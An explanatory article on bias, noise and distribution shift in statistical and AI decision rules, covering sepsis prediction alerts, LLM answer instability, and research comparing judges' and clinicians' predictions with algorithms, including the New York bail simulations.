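# Bias and unpredictability of learned decision systems under distribution shift

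## What bias, noise and distribution shift are

Hospitals, courts, employers and welfare offices use statistical rules and AI models to make decisions about people, or to advise the professionals who make them. Part of the appeal is consistency, since a formula does not get tired and treats identical files identically. It is harder to establish whether these systems are also less biased than people, and whether anyone can foresee their mistakes on cases unlike the ones they learned from. Answering either question requires distinguishing a few terms that people often confuse in everyday speech.

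A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has all the parts of such a system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tests an alert sold by the software company Epic and trained by Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, on its own records. Every 15 minutes, the software uses a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and medication to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A hospital that acts on the scores picks a threshold, and any score above it alerts the staff. The software is a decision rule, which is a fixed procedure, often learned from data, that turns the recorded facts of a case into a score or decision. Its training data were about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023, and the population behind those visits, with its mix of patients and illnesses, is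 the training distribution. The outcome is what the rule tries to predict, here whether the patient develops sepsis. The decision is high-stakes because mistakes do serious harm that is hard to undo. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, while a false alarm can mean needless antibiotics and takes nurses away from other patients.

A bail hearing has the same structure. The facts are the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, and the outcome is whether the defendant returns to court.

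### Systematic error, group disparity and noise

In statistics, "bias" means systematic error, which does not average out to zero. In everyday speech, it usually means group disparity, a difference between social groups in decisions or error rates. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency-department study in which women and men reported similar pain, but 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. This is a group disparity, but it does not establish where the systematic error lies, since the doctors may have undertreated the women, overtreated the men, or both.

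Systematic error and disparity between groups can also occur without each other. A rule that overstates everyone's risk by ten percentage points has a large systematic error but no disparity. If a rule instead overstates risk by ten points for half the population and understates it by ten points for the other half, it is right on average but has a large disparity.

Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, between judges or within one judge over time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made the term popular, and *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies it to cancer radiotherapy. If three doctors all draw the outline of a tumour too small in the same place, they share a bias. If their outlines scatter around the true edge, some too large and some too small, that is noise. One identity ties the two to total error:

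mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 6 years, and three judges who read the same file give 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 7, so the bias is 1 year. Their distances from that average are −2, 0 and 2, and the mean of the squares is 8/3, or 2.67. This is the variance, which is noise squared (the noise itself is about 1.63 years). The judges' errors against the right answer are −1, 1 and 3, and the mean of their squares is 11/3, or 3.67, which equals the squared bias (1) plus the variance (2.67). This is always true, because each judge's error is the judge's distance from the group average plus the average's distance from the right answer. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because distances from an average add up to zero.

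So noise counts in full, even where errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. A defendant sentenced to nine years is not helped by a more lenient judge in another courtroom. Unlike bias, we can measure noise without knowing the right answer. The variance is 2.67 whatever the proper sentence is, but calculating the bias requires knowing that the proper sentence is 6 years, which no court can look up. Squaring the errors is a choice. It treats a year too many and a year too few as equally bad, and many people would not give a needless detention and a mistaken release the same weight.

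Noise between judges has two parts. The nine-year judge may be harsher than the others in every case, which is level noise, or harsher only towards this sort of offence, which is pattern noise. The squares of these two parts again add up to the square of the total noise between judges. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, the effect of temporary conditions such as fatigue. Researchers cannot separate these parts using a single case, so a study of noise needs several judges and several cases. In such studies of working professionals, including judges and doctors, researchers have found a good deal of noise.

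### Why a rule without noise can still be arbitrary and wrong

An ordinary decision rule is arithmetic, so the same input always gives the same score. Its noise on a rerun is therefore zero, and all of its squared error on a case comes from bias. It can still be less accurate than the judges. In the example, a rule that gave every defendant 9 years would have a bias of 3 and a mean squared error of 9, more than double that of the three judges who disagree.

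A learned system's prediction may also be arbitrary. The training of a neural network starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained models 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients and changed only the seed. For patients whose true risk lay between 40% and 50%, the predictions of their larger network typically spread over about 14 percentage points. Logistic regression, an older and simpler method, gave identical predictions every time when they fitted it with a procedure that involves no chance. When they drew a new set of 500 patients for each round of training, the spread rose to 49 points for the network and 26 for logistic regression. Yet all the models had nearly the same overall accuracy, between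 72% and 74%, so a standard test would have shown little difference between them.

A hospital installs only one of those hundred networks. It always gives the same score for the same inputs, but whether a patient near the threshold gets treatment may depend on the random seed. Miller and Blume call this procedural arbitrariness. It is one form of underspecification, in which many different rules fit the training data equally well. Its effect on decisions depends on where the threshold lies. In records of real heart-attack patients, with a threshold near 7% risk, the predictions varied most for patients far above the threshold, so much of that variation would not have changed a decision.

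Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions about a case file, are an exception because rerunning one on the same input can change its answer. They usually pick each word partly by chance. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran an LLM ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases and compared its yes-or-no decisions. Two runs on the same patient disagreed 8.7% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, removed the disagreement in three of the four models run on the researchers' own machines, but a model accessed over the internet still gave inconsistent decisions.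 *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) also found inconsistent answers in leading models of 2024 when each of 500 hard questions was asked 20 times at temperature zero.

The word "variance" therefore needs to specify whether the judge, the seed or the run varies. Classical statistics mostly deals with variance across retraining. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the errors of one finished model, rerun on the same task, into bias and variance, and calls the share due to variance error-incoherence. The three judges would score 2.67/3.67, or 73%, on this measure. In the models tested, the share rose with the length of the model's reasoning.

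Noise can also look like a disparity between groups. Auditors commonly change only the patient's stated race or sex and count how often the decision flips, but some decisions would have flipped even if nothing had changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate how many. If a model prescribes an opioid with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the probability differs between two groups by *d*, the expected flip rate is the average of the two groups' own disagreement rates plus *d*². With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the model's disagreement with itself produces flips in 49% of comparisons, and the ten-point difference between groups raises that only to 50%. A raw count of flips can hardly detect such a gap, so auditors have to check whether the flips go against one group more often than the other.

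### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write *X* for the recorded facts of a case and *Y* for its outcome. The joint distribution P(*X*,*Y*) states how often each combination of facts and outcome occurs, and distribution shift means any difference between the P(*X*,*Y*) behind the training data and the one that the rule meets in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(*X*,*Y*) = P(*X*) · P(*Y*|*X*) = P(*Y*) · P(*X*|*Y*)

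P(*Y*|*X*) is the chance of the outcome for people with given facts, and P(*X*|*Y*) is how common those facts are among people with a given outcome. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(*X*) changes but P(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to an older population. A rule that had P(*Y*|*X*) exactly right would still give each patient the correct probabilities. But real rules are approximations, and they tend to be least accurate where training cases were scarce.

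In label shift, P(*Y*) changes while P(*X*|*Y*) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of infectious disease, where prevention reduces the number of infections but doesn't change the symptoms of those infected. As an invented illustration, suppose a symptom appears in 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. If 10% of patients are infected, 47% of those with the symptom have the infection. If prevention cuts the infection rate to 2%, only 14% of them do, and a rule that still assigns them a 47% risk raises far too many alarms.

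Concept shift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), or what the facts imply. Butler and colleagues recount how the medical definition of sepsis changed in this way when the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ damage. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions now in use to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. In the courts, new text-message reminders could also cause concept shift if defendants with the same record then missed fewer hearings.

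Real shifts seldom belong to a single type. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures more common than not in healthcare, and they add that the statistics alone may not reveal the cause. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the input data look different. The analysts assume covariate shift and give more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, which barely helps. The model fails because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be recalibrated. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem with scanners, where an unchanged disease looks different in the image, and calls it conditional shift.

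### New kinds of case and reversed correlations

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes a distinction that applies across these types, between diversity shift and correlation shift. In diversity shift, the new data contain kinds of case that the training data lacked. In correlation shift, the features are familiar but their relation to the outcome has changed or even reversed. A standard laboratory example of correlation shift uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In training, the colour goes with the right answer, so a model can do well by relying on colour. In the test, the relation is reversed, so a model that relies on colour makes errors.

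A rule learned from pneumonia records implied that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because the hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could safely go home would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the correlation from patients with asthma.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes diversity shift in tabular data as a broader form of covariate shift, in which new cases fall in a region the training data left empty while the process linking facts to outcomes stays the same. The training data cannot confirm that the process stays the same. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that where the old data contain no comparable cases, the old P(*Y*|*X*)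 has no definite value, so the usual measure of concept shift is undefined there. For example, anyone who applies a model trained only on adults to newborns is assuming, without evidence from the training data, that its rule holds for them.

### Measuring performance, and what "predictable" means

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should fall ill. The sepsis scores at Mass General Brigham are not calibrated when read as percentages, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

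AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a rule scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. The Boston rule, trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, had an AUC of 0.89 on that definition and 0.94 and 0.85 on the other two. Changing the definition can therefore raise or lower a rule's AUC.

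External validation means testing a finished rule on data from a place, time or population not used to build it. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, a rule built at one hospital had an AUC of 0.73 there and 0.65 at a second. Patients returned to hospital at similar rates in both places, so a difference in how common the outcome was does not explain the drop. The drop may be due to chance, because the second hospital had only 127 patients.

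For high-stakes decisions, a system is predictable if people can know in advance how often it will err, on whom and in which direction. A predictable system can still be inaccurate, like a scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy. Predictability also differs from repeatability. A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same input, but its error rate may be unknown at a new hospital. A noisy LLM may have a well-known error rate even though its outputs vary.

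Dutta and colleagues provided much of this information for the Boston alert. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of the visits with sepsis and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest, so staff would have to examine about nine patients to find one true case. It was weaker in intensive care, where the AUC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.76, compared with 0.90 in the emergency department. All of these figures describe one health system over six months of 2024. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product at four other health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another. A hospital that used 37 when it needed 14 would miss more cases than it had planned for, and staff could not detect the error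 from the software's scores.

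## Comparisons of experts and statistical rules on past cases

We need to know how well professionals do before we can tell whether a decision rule improves on them. The most direct way to measure the noise in their judgments is to give several of them the same cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, price the same customers independently. The typical difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average. For example, one might quote $7,250 and another $12,750.

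Courts rarely hear the same case twice, but many assign cases to judges at random or nearly so. Each judge then gets a similar mix of cases, so a large difference in their decisions must come from the judges. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report extreme variation between asylum judges under random assignment. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found that the most lenient fifth of judges in New York City's bail courts released 83% of defendants and the strictest fifth about 61%. Such differences in overall leniency are level noise, and they do not show which judges were right.

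There is also evidence of bias in judges' decisions. White defendants in New York go free before trial more often than Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes two-thirds of that gap to the judges' decisions, after accounting for the two groups' average risk of misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list archival studies of sentencing in which judges appear to have treated women more leniently and members of other social groups more harshly. Some judges' decisions also alternate more often than they would by chance, as if the judges believed that the opposite ruling was due after a run of similar ones.

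Experiments can isolate the cause more cleanly, because the researcher writes the case and changes one detail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several in which professional judges showed anchoring, where a number the judge has just heard pulls the judgment towards it, and framing effects, where different wording of the same information leads to a different decision. Judges in these experiments also neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general. In a study of English bail decisions by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule using only two facts best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Judges may therefore use much less of the file than they believe, although a simple rule of thumb can still be accurate. These findings don't show how often judges' predictions turn out wrong or whether a formula would do better, which requires comparing the two on the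 same people.

### Burgess's parole study and Meehl's question

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known comparison in 1928. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe how he recorded 21 facts about each offender in 3,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons, such as the crime, the sentence and the offender's age. His rule gave each offender one point for every fact that experts considered favourable. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

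Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Recht reports that when two of them predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and when they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's count, with a cutoff of ten points, was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% of the time when it predicted a violation. Grove and Meehl, who refer to three psychiatrists, instead say that the psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the count did, and failure markedly worse. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone. Burgess had not tuned any weights to the outcomes, so his rule is unlikely to have done well merely by fitting the quirks of his own data.

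By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in a book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only whether a formula or an expert's informal judgment more accurately predicts which of a small set of outcomes will occur, given a fixed body of recorded data. One such prediction is whether a man will violate parole. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient. The data could be of any sort, including an interviewer's impressions, as long as somebody recorded them in a form a machine could use. A clinician might still be needed to collect the facts, even if a formula then combined them.

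In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. In 1941 Wittman tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. It combined 30 ratings, many of them as impressionistic as "anal-erotic" character. The scale placed about 81% of 343 patients in the correct category out of five possible outcomes, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff's own colleagues judged the outcomes, which if anything should have helped the staff.

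### What counts as "better" in the reviews

The best-known summary of this research is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which covers 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education, criminal justice and business, with 617 separate comparisons. It included a study only if the expert had at least as much information as the rule, and in most of the studies the expert had more. It also excluded some studies in which experts could decline to predict difficult cases while the rule had to predict them all.

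People quote this review's results differently, mainly because they must choose how large a difference counts as a win. Grove and Meehl, reporting early results from the same 136 studies, took the median difference within each study and put it on a common scale. They declared a winner if the difference was at least 0.1, which corresponds to a rule that is right 60% of the time against an expert who is right 50%. By this standard, the rule won 64 studies, the expert won 8, and 64 were roughly even. The 2000 article gives ranges because the shares changed with the method of analysis, and it puts the average advantage of rules at about 10%. Recht describes the margin for a win as about five percentage points, half the margin in Grove and Meehl's example.

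Six years later, Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and again found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The advantage was 13% in the strictest set of 48 comparisons. However, a more recent review of medical prognosis by Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found no general advantage for rules. Across 41 studies, the median AUC was 0.73 for prediction models and 0.71 for clinicians.

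| Review | Rule better | About equal | Expert better | Cut-off for "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl | 47% of 136 studies | 47% | 6% | 0.1 on a common scale, e.g. 60% right against 50% |
| Grove and colleagues | 33–47% of the same studies | the remainder | 6–16% | "substantially" more accurate; shares vary with the analysis |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, as Recht counts them | 52% of 48 comparisons | 38% | 10% | none stated in Recht's summary |
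| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 25% of 124 comparisons | 47% | 28% | statistically significant difference in AUC |

The older reviews agree that experts seldom outperform statistical rules by much. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts could beat the rules but did not find one, because the eight exceptions where experts did better had nothing obvious in common. Experts' training and experience made almost no difference. Experts did worse relative to the rules when the data included an interview, which many of them would consider their best source.

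The medical review makes it harder to generalise. In it, 39 of the 41 studies were rated as having a high risk of bias, and a test of statistical significance can miss a real difference in a small study. Still, a median AUC gap of 0.02 would be surprising if rules were much better at ranking patients. Only four studies compared calibration, which AUC does not measure, and the models did better in those. On this evidence, doctors rank patients by risk about as well as the models do but are worse at estimating how large the risk is, which matters whenever treatment depends on a risk threshold.

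### Why scoring by averages favours a rule

Recht argues that the advantage of rules in Meehl's contests holds "almost by definition", because of how the contests keep score. The argument needs only a little algebra. Each person *i* has a record *x*ᵢ and an outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster makes a prediction *p*ᵢ, and a scoring function *S*(*p*,*y*) gives the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The forecaster's overall score is the average penalty over all *N* people:

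average penalty = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *S*(*p*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Under Meehl's terms a prediction can depend only on the record, so people with identical records get identical predictions. We can therefore sort people into groups with the same record. Let *n*ₓ be the number of people with record *x*, and *q*ₓ the fraction of them for whom the event happens. The same average is then

average penalty = Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) · [*q*ₓ *S*(*p*(*x*),1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*(*x*),0)]

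Each group's prediction appears only in that group's bracket, so we can minimize the total by minimizing each bracket separately. Apart from the prediction and the scoring function, the bracket contains only the group's outcome rate, *q*ₓ. For any scoring function, the best prediction for a group therefore depends only on that rate.

Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Predicting 0.3 for everyone gives the lowest average penalty, 0.21. An expert who cannot tell who will reoffend might instead predict 0.1 for half of the parolees and 0.5 for the other half. These predictions are right on average, but their average penalty is 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the expert's squared noise, because each prediction is 0.2 away from 0.3 and the square of 0.2 is 0.04.

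If the contest instead scores yes-or-no predictions by counting errors, the best answer is that none of the 100 will reoffend, which is right 70 times. If a missed offence counts as four times as bad as a needless detention, the best decision is to detain all 100, because 30 missed offences would be as bad as 120 needless detentions, and detaining everyone causes only 70. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of score determines the best decision. A court that adopts a decision rule therefore also adopts somebody's view of how the two errors compare.

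We can calculate the rates in this argument only after the outcomes are known. A rule used in practice has to rely on rates from past cases, and it does well only if people with the same record continue to have similar outcomes. The argument therefore assumes no concept shift. Recht points out that when outcomes look nothing like the past, neither the expert nor the rule can predict well, and that in practice statistical rules often lose accuracy quickly as populations change.

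A rule's accuracy also depends on how many past cases share a record. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, calculated that even if they reduced every fact about New York defendants to two values, their 569,265 cases would fall into 134,062 groups, averaging about four people each. That is too few to estimate a rate well. A rule used in practice therefore has to combine similar records, and its assumptions about which similarities matter can be wrong. The algebra shows that no forecaster limited to the record can beat the best function of it, but not how close any rule in use comes to that function.

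### The broken leg

One objection to statistical rules is that experts can notice things the record leaves out. Meehl himself gave the classic example. A table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would put the chance near zero, but the table has no entry for broken legs, so its estimate stays at 90%.

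Meehl accepted that clinicians could see such things, but replied that we can check how often they are right when they make an exception. A clinician who says "this one is different" is making a prediction, and if we collect enough of these predictions, we can count how many were right. If they are less accurate than the table's predictions, we should ignore them, however confident the clinician feels.

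This reply turns a philosophical objection into an empirical one, and the early evidence went against the experts. Sarbin's counsellors had plenty of opportunity to find broken legs, as did most of the experts in the 136 studies, who had more information than the rule used. Real broken legs are probably rare, and experts think they see many more than there are. But an average over all cases doesn't show whether a few experts are good at spotting exceptions. That requires following individual experts through many cases, which their own decisions make difficult in most professions.

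### Missing outcomes and omitted aims

When a judge detains a defendant, no one can learn whether that defendant would have returned to court. Past data therefore contain outcomes only for released defendants, which is the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

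A rule trained on such data learns P(*Y*|*X*, released), the chance of a missed hearing among released people with a given record. To decide whom to release, a court needs P(*Y*|*X*), the chance among everyone with that record. The two are equal if judges choose among people with the same record by irrelevant cues, but differ if judges use relevant information that is missing from the record. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that the judge sees and the algorithm does not. In an invented case, 100 young defendants have the same record and 20 of them have the tattoo. Of those 20, 12 would miss court, and of the other 80, 8 would. If the judge detains everyone with a tattoo, the data contain 80 releases and 8 missed hearings, a rate of 10%, while the rate for the whole group is 20%. A rule that released all 100 based on these data would lead to 20 missed hearings when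 its designers expected 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that the earlier psychological comparisons largely ignored this problem, for example by following only the applicants whom an employer had hired. This weakens some of the evidence behind the older reviews, but the problem affects hiring decisions much more than medical diagnoses, which doctors can often confirm for every patient.

The omitted payoff problem arises when the professional has aims that the rule does not measure. A judge passing sentence considers retribution, deterrence and remorse as well as the risk of a new crime, so a rule that predicts new crimes better than the judge would not necessarily give better sentences. Two judges who agree on every risk can also differ in leniency because one minds needless detention more than the other, even if neither has made a prediction error.

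### The New York bail simulations

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions because the law limits what judges should aim for. In New York, judges setting bail were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a decision rule made of many small decision trees, using age, current charge and criminal record but not race. They call a failure to appear a "crime" in their New York results, so the main reductions in crime they report are reductions in missed hearings.

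The rule had an AUC of only 0.71, but it identified some very high-risk defendants whom judges were releasing. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants the rule ranked riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court. This alone does not prove that the judges were mistaken, because they may have known the risk and thought detention worse.

To separate these explanations, the researchers compared judges who differed in leniency but heard similar cases. If a lenient judge releases 83% of defendants, a stricter one releases 76%, and both rank defendants correctly by risk, the stricter judge should detain everyone the lenient judge would detain, plus the riskiest of the rest. In New York, the second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all of their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third of those detentions came from that group, and the rest were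 spread over people at lower risk. These judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient judges did, and reduced missed hearings by 9.9%. If they had detained defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 2.8 points.

This comparison largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because it starts with the people lenient judges released, whose behaviour is on record, and the only decision is which of them to detain. It assumes that lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting hidden risks. The researchers tested this assumption by training a model on the people lenient judges had released and applying it to those stricter judges had released. Its predictions of risk were about right, whereas they would have been too low if the lenient judges had screened people better.

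The most quoted figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the rule reorders everyone and so releases some people whom the judges detained. The researchers had to impute outcomes for these people from released people with similar records, and the tattoo example shows how that step can go wrong. With the number of releases unchanged, the simulated rule reduced missed hearings by up to 24.7%. With the number of missed hearings unchanged, it reduced jailing by up to 41.9%. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the gains fell to about 14% fewer missed hearings or 19% less jailing, so a good part of the estimated gains, but not all, depends on the imputed outcomes.

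The rule also did better on outcomes it was not trained to predict. Ranking people by their risk of missing court would have reduced re-arrests by 11% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail would have risen slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but the researchers found that an adjusted ranking could reduce missed hearings, jailing and racial disparities together. These results make it less likely that the judges were sacrificing accuracy for some other aim. In a separate set of 151,461 felony cases from 40 large counties, where the rule predicted both missed hearings and re-arrest, the corresponding gains were smaller, with either 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing.

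Part of the judges' problem was noise. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This model did better than the judges themselves, so whatever made judges depart from their usual practice, such as a mood or a defendant's appearance, did more harm than good on average. The judges also made a systematic error. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor and detain low-risk people charged with something serious.

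Two features of the simulation limit how well its results apply to a real court. It assumes that judges follow the rule in every case. Its main results also come from randomly splitting the same five years of cases, so the rule was tested on new people from its training distribution. The researchers also tested the rule on a later period in the same city, but another city or a change in the law would be a harder test.

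### Which judges err, and which ones add something

Kleinberg and colleagues mostly pool the judges, as if they all had the same aims and private information. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, drops these assumptions and examines the New York judges one at a time. For each judge, Rambachan tests whether any set of aims, combined with any private information, could reconcile the decisions with accurate predictions.

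The test puts an upper limit on the share of detained defendants who would have missed court. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants of some type and that 20 of these miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court too, at most 30 of the 100 would. A stricter judge who sees the same type of defendant releases 70, of whom 15 miss court. The 30 whom this judge detained can then include at most 15 who would have missed court, or 50%. If the same judge also releases another type of defendant, 55% of whom miss court, the judge has detained lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk ones. Private information about the defendants can't explain this, because a judge who used it accurately would have detained the people most likely to miss court.

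A judge's apparent mistake could instead reflect a different aim, such as leniency to the young. Rambachan therefore compares only defendants who are alike in the features that judges may care about for their own sake, and repeats the analysis with different sets of these features, such as race and age or race and the seriousness of the charge. Among the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 20% made systematic mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig describe these mistakes as underreaction, meaning that the judges distinguished too little between people at low and high risk.

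The estimate of 20% is a minimum, so the remaining judges may also make mistakes. It also depends on having listed the right features. If judges care about a defendant's family, and family circumstances also affect the chance of a missed hearing, the test could count compassion as error. In the earlier study, Kleinberg and colleagues found that their rule outperformed all 25 of the busiest judges, but under weaker assumptions the same city's data establish mistakes for only about five.

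Rambachan simulated replacing judges' decisions with those of a statistical rule. The outcome was measured as a weighted sum of missed hearings and detentions, under the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes. Replacing only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where the judges' mistakes were concentrated, never made the outcome worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing all of the decisions could make it up to 25% worse, depending on the weights.

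Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, come closest to carrying out the check that Meehl proposed for clinicians who claim to see a broken leg. They studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They compared each judge's rate of misconduct, meaning missed hearings and new arrests, with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same number of people, so a judge is not penalized for overriding only to be more lenient. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants by extrapolating from judges with different release rates.

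Overall, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. About six of the 62 judges, or 10%, did better than the algorithm, which is a small number to generalise from.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records, but they made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict a lot. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental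 health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. So some experts can recognise when a fact the algorithm lacks should change the prediction. To benefit from this, a court has to identify those judges, and neither experience nor political affiliation distinguished them here.

The quality of the rule matters as much as the quality of the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools in one review. They also describe Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of data from a randomised trial, in which the widely used Public Safety Assessment did worse than judges working alone. Its recommendations produced more errors overall, especially false alarms, so it would have imposed cash bail more harshly than necessary. That tool adds up nine factors with rounded weights, whereas the New York rule learned from hundreds of thousands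 of local cases. The New York rule's success is therefore little evidence of how well a simple score would perform in a court that imports it from elsewhere.

### Laboratory tests of recidivism prediction

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using only defendants whose later behaviour is known. They also give people and the algorithm the same facts, as Meehl's question requires. Their weakness is that the participants are usually members of the public, recruited online, who read a short description of a defendant and predict whether he or she will commit another crime.

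In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that online workers with little or no experience of the task predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that is also the subject of a long dispute about racial fairness. *Psychological AI* cites the result as a reason to doubt complicated proprietary models, since COMPAS draws on more than 130 variables. The result reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it is doubtful evidence for human judgment, because Dressel and Farid told participants after every case whether they had been right. This let them learn how common reoffending was and correct themselves. Judges work without such feedback. Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people who received no immediate feedback were considerably less accurate, and that algorithms outperformed them.

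Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the good human performance in 2018 was probably an artefact of the feedback. They add that even the harder experiments are easier for people than a courtroom, because the descriptions contain only a few relevant facts in the same order each time, while a judge must also consider police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner. But the descriptions leave out everything that Angelova's better judges used to their advantage. The laboratory results therefore apply to Meehl's comparison, in which experts and rules use identical records, and do not show what experts add when they have more information than the rule.

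Some experiments also let participants see an algorithm's prediction before settling on their own. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. In another, Green and Chen found that participants who saw the algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone.

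## How biased data produce biased decision rules

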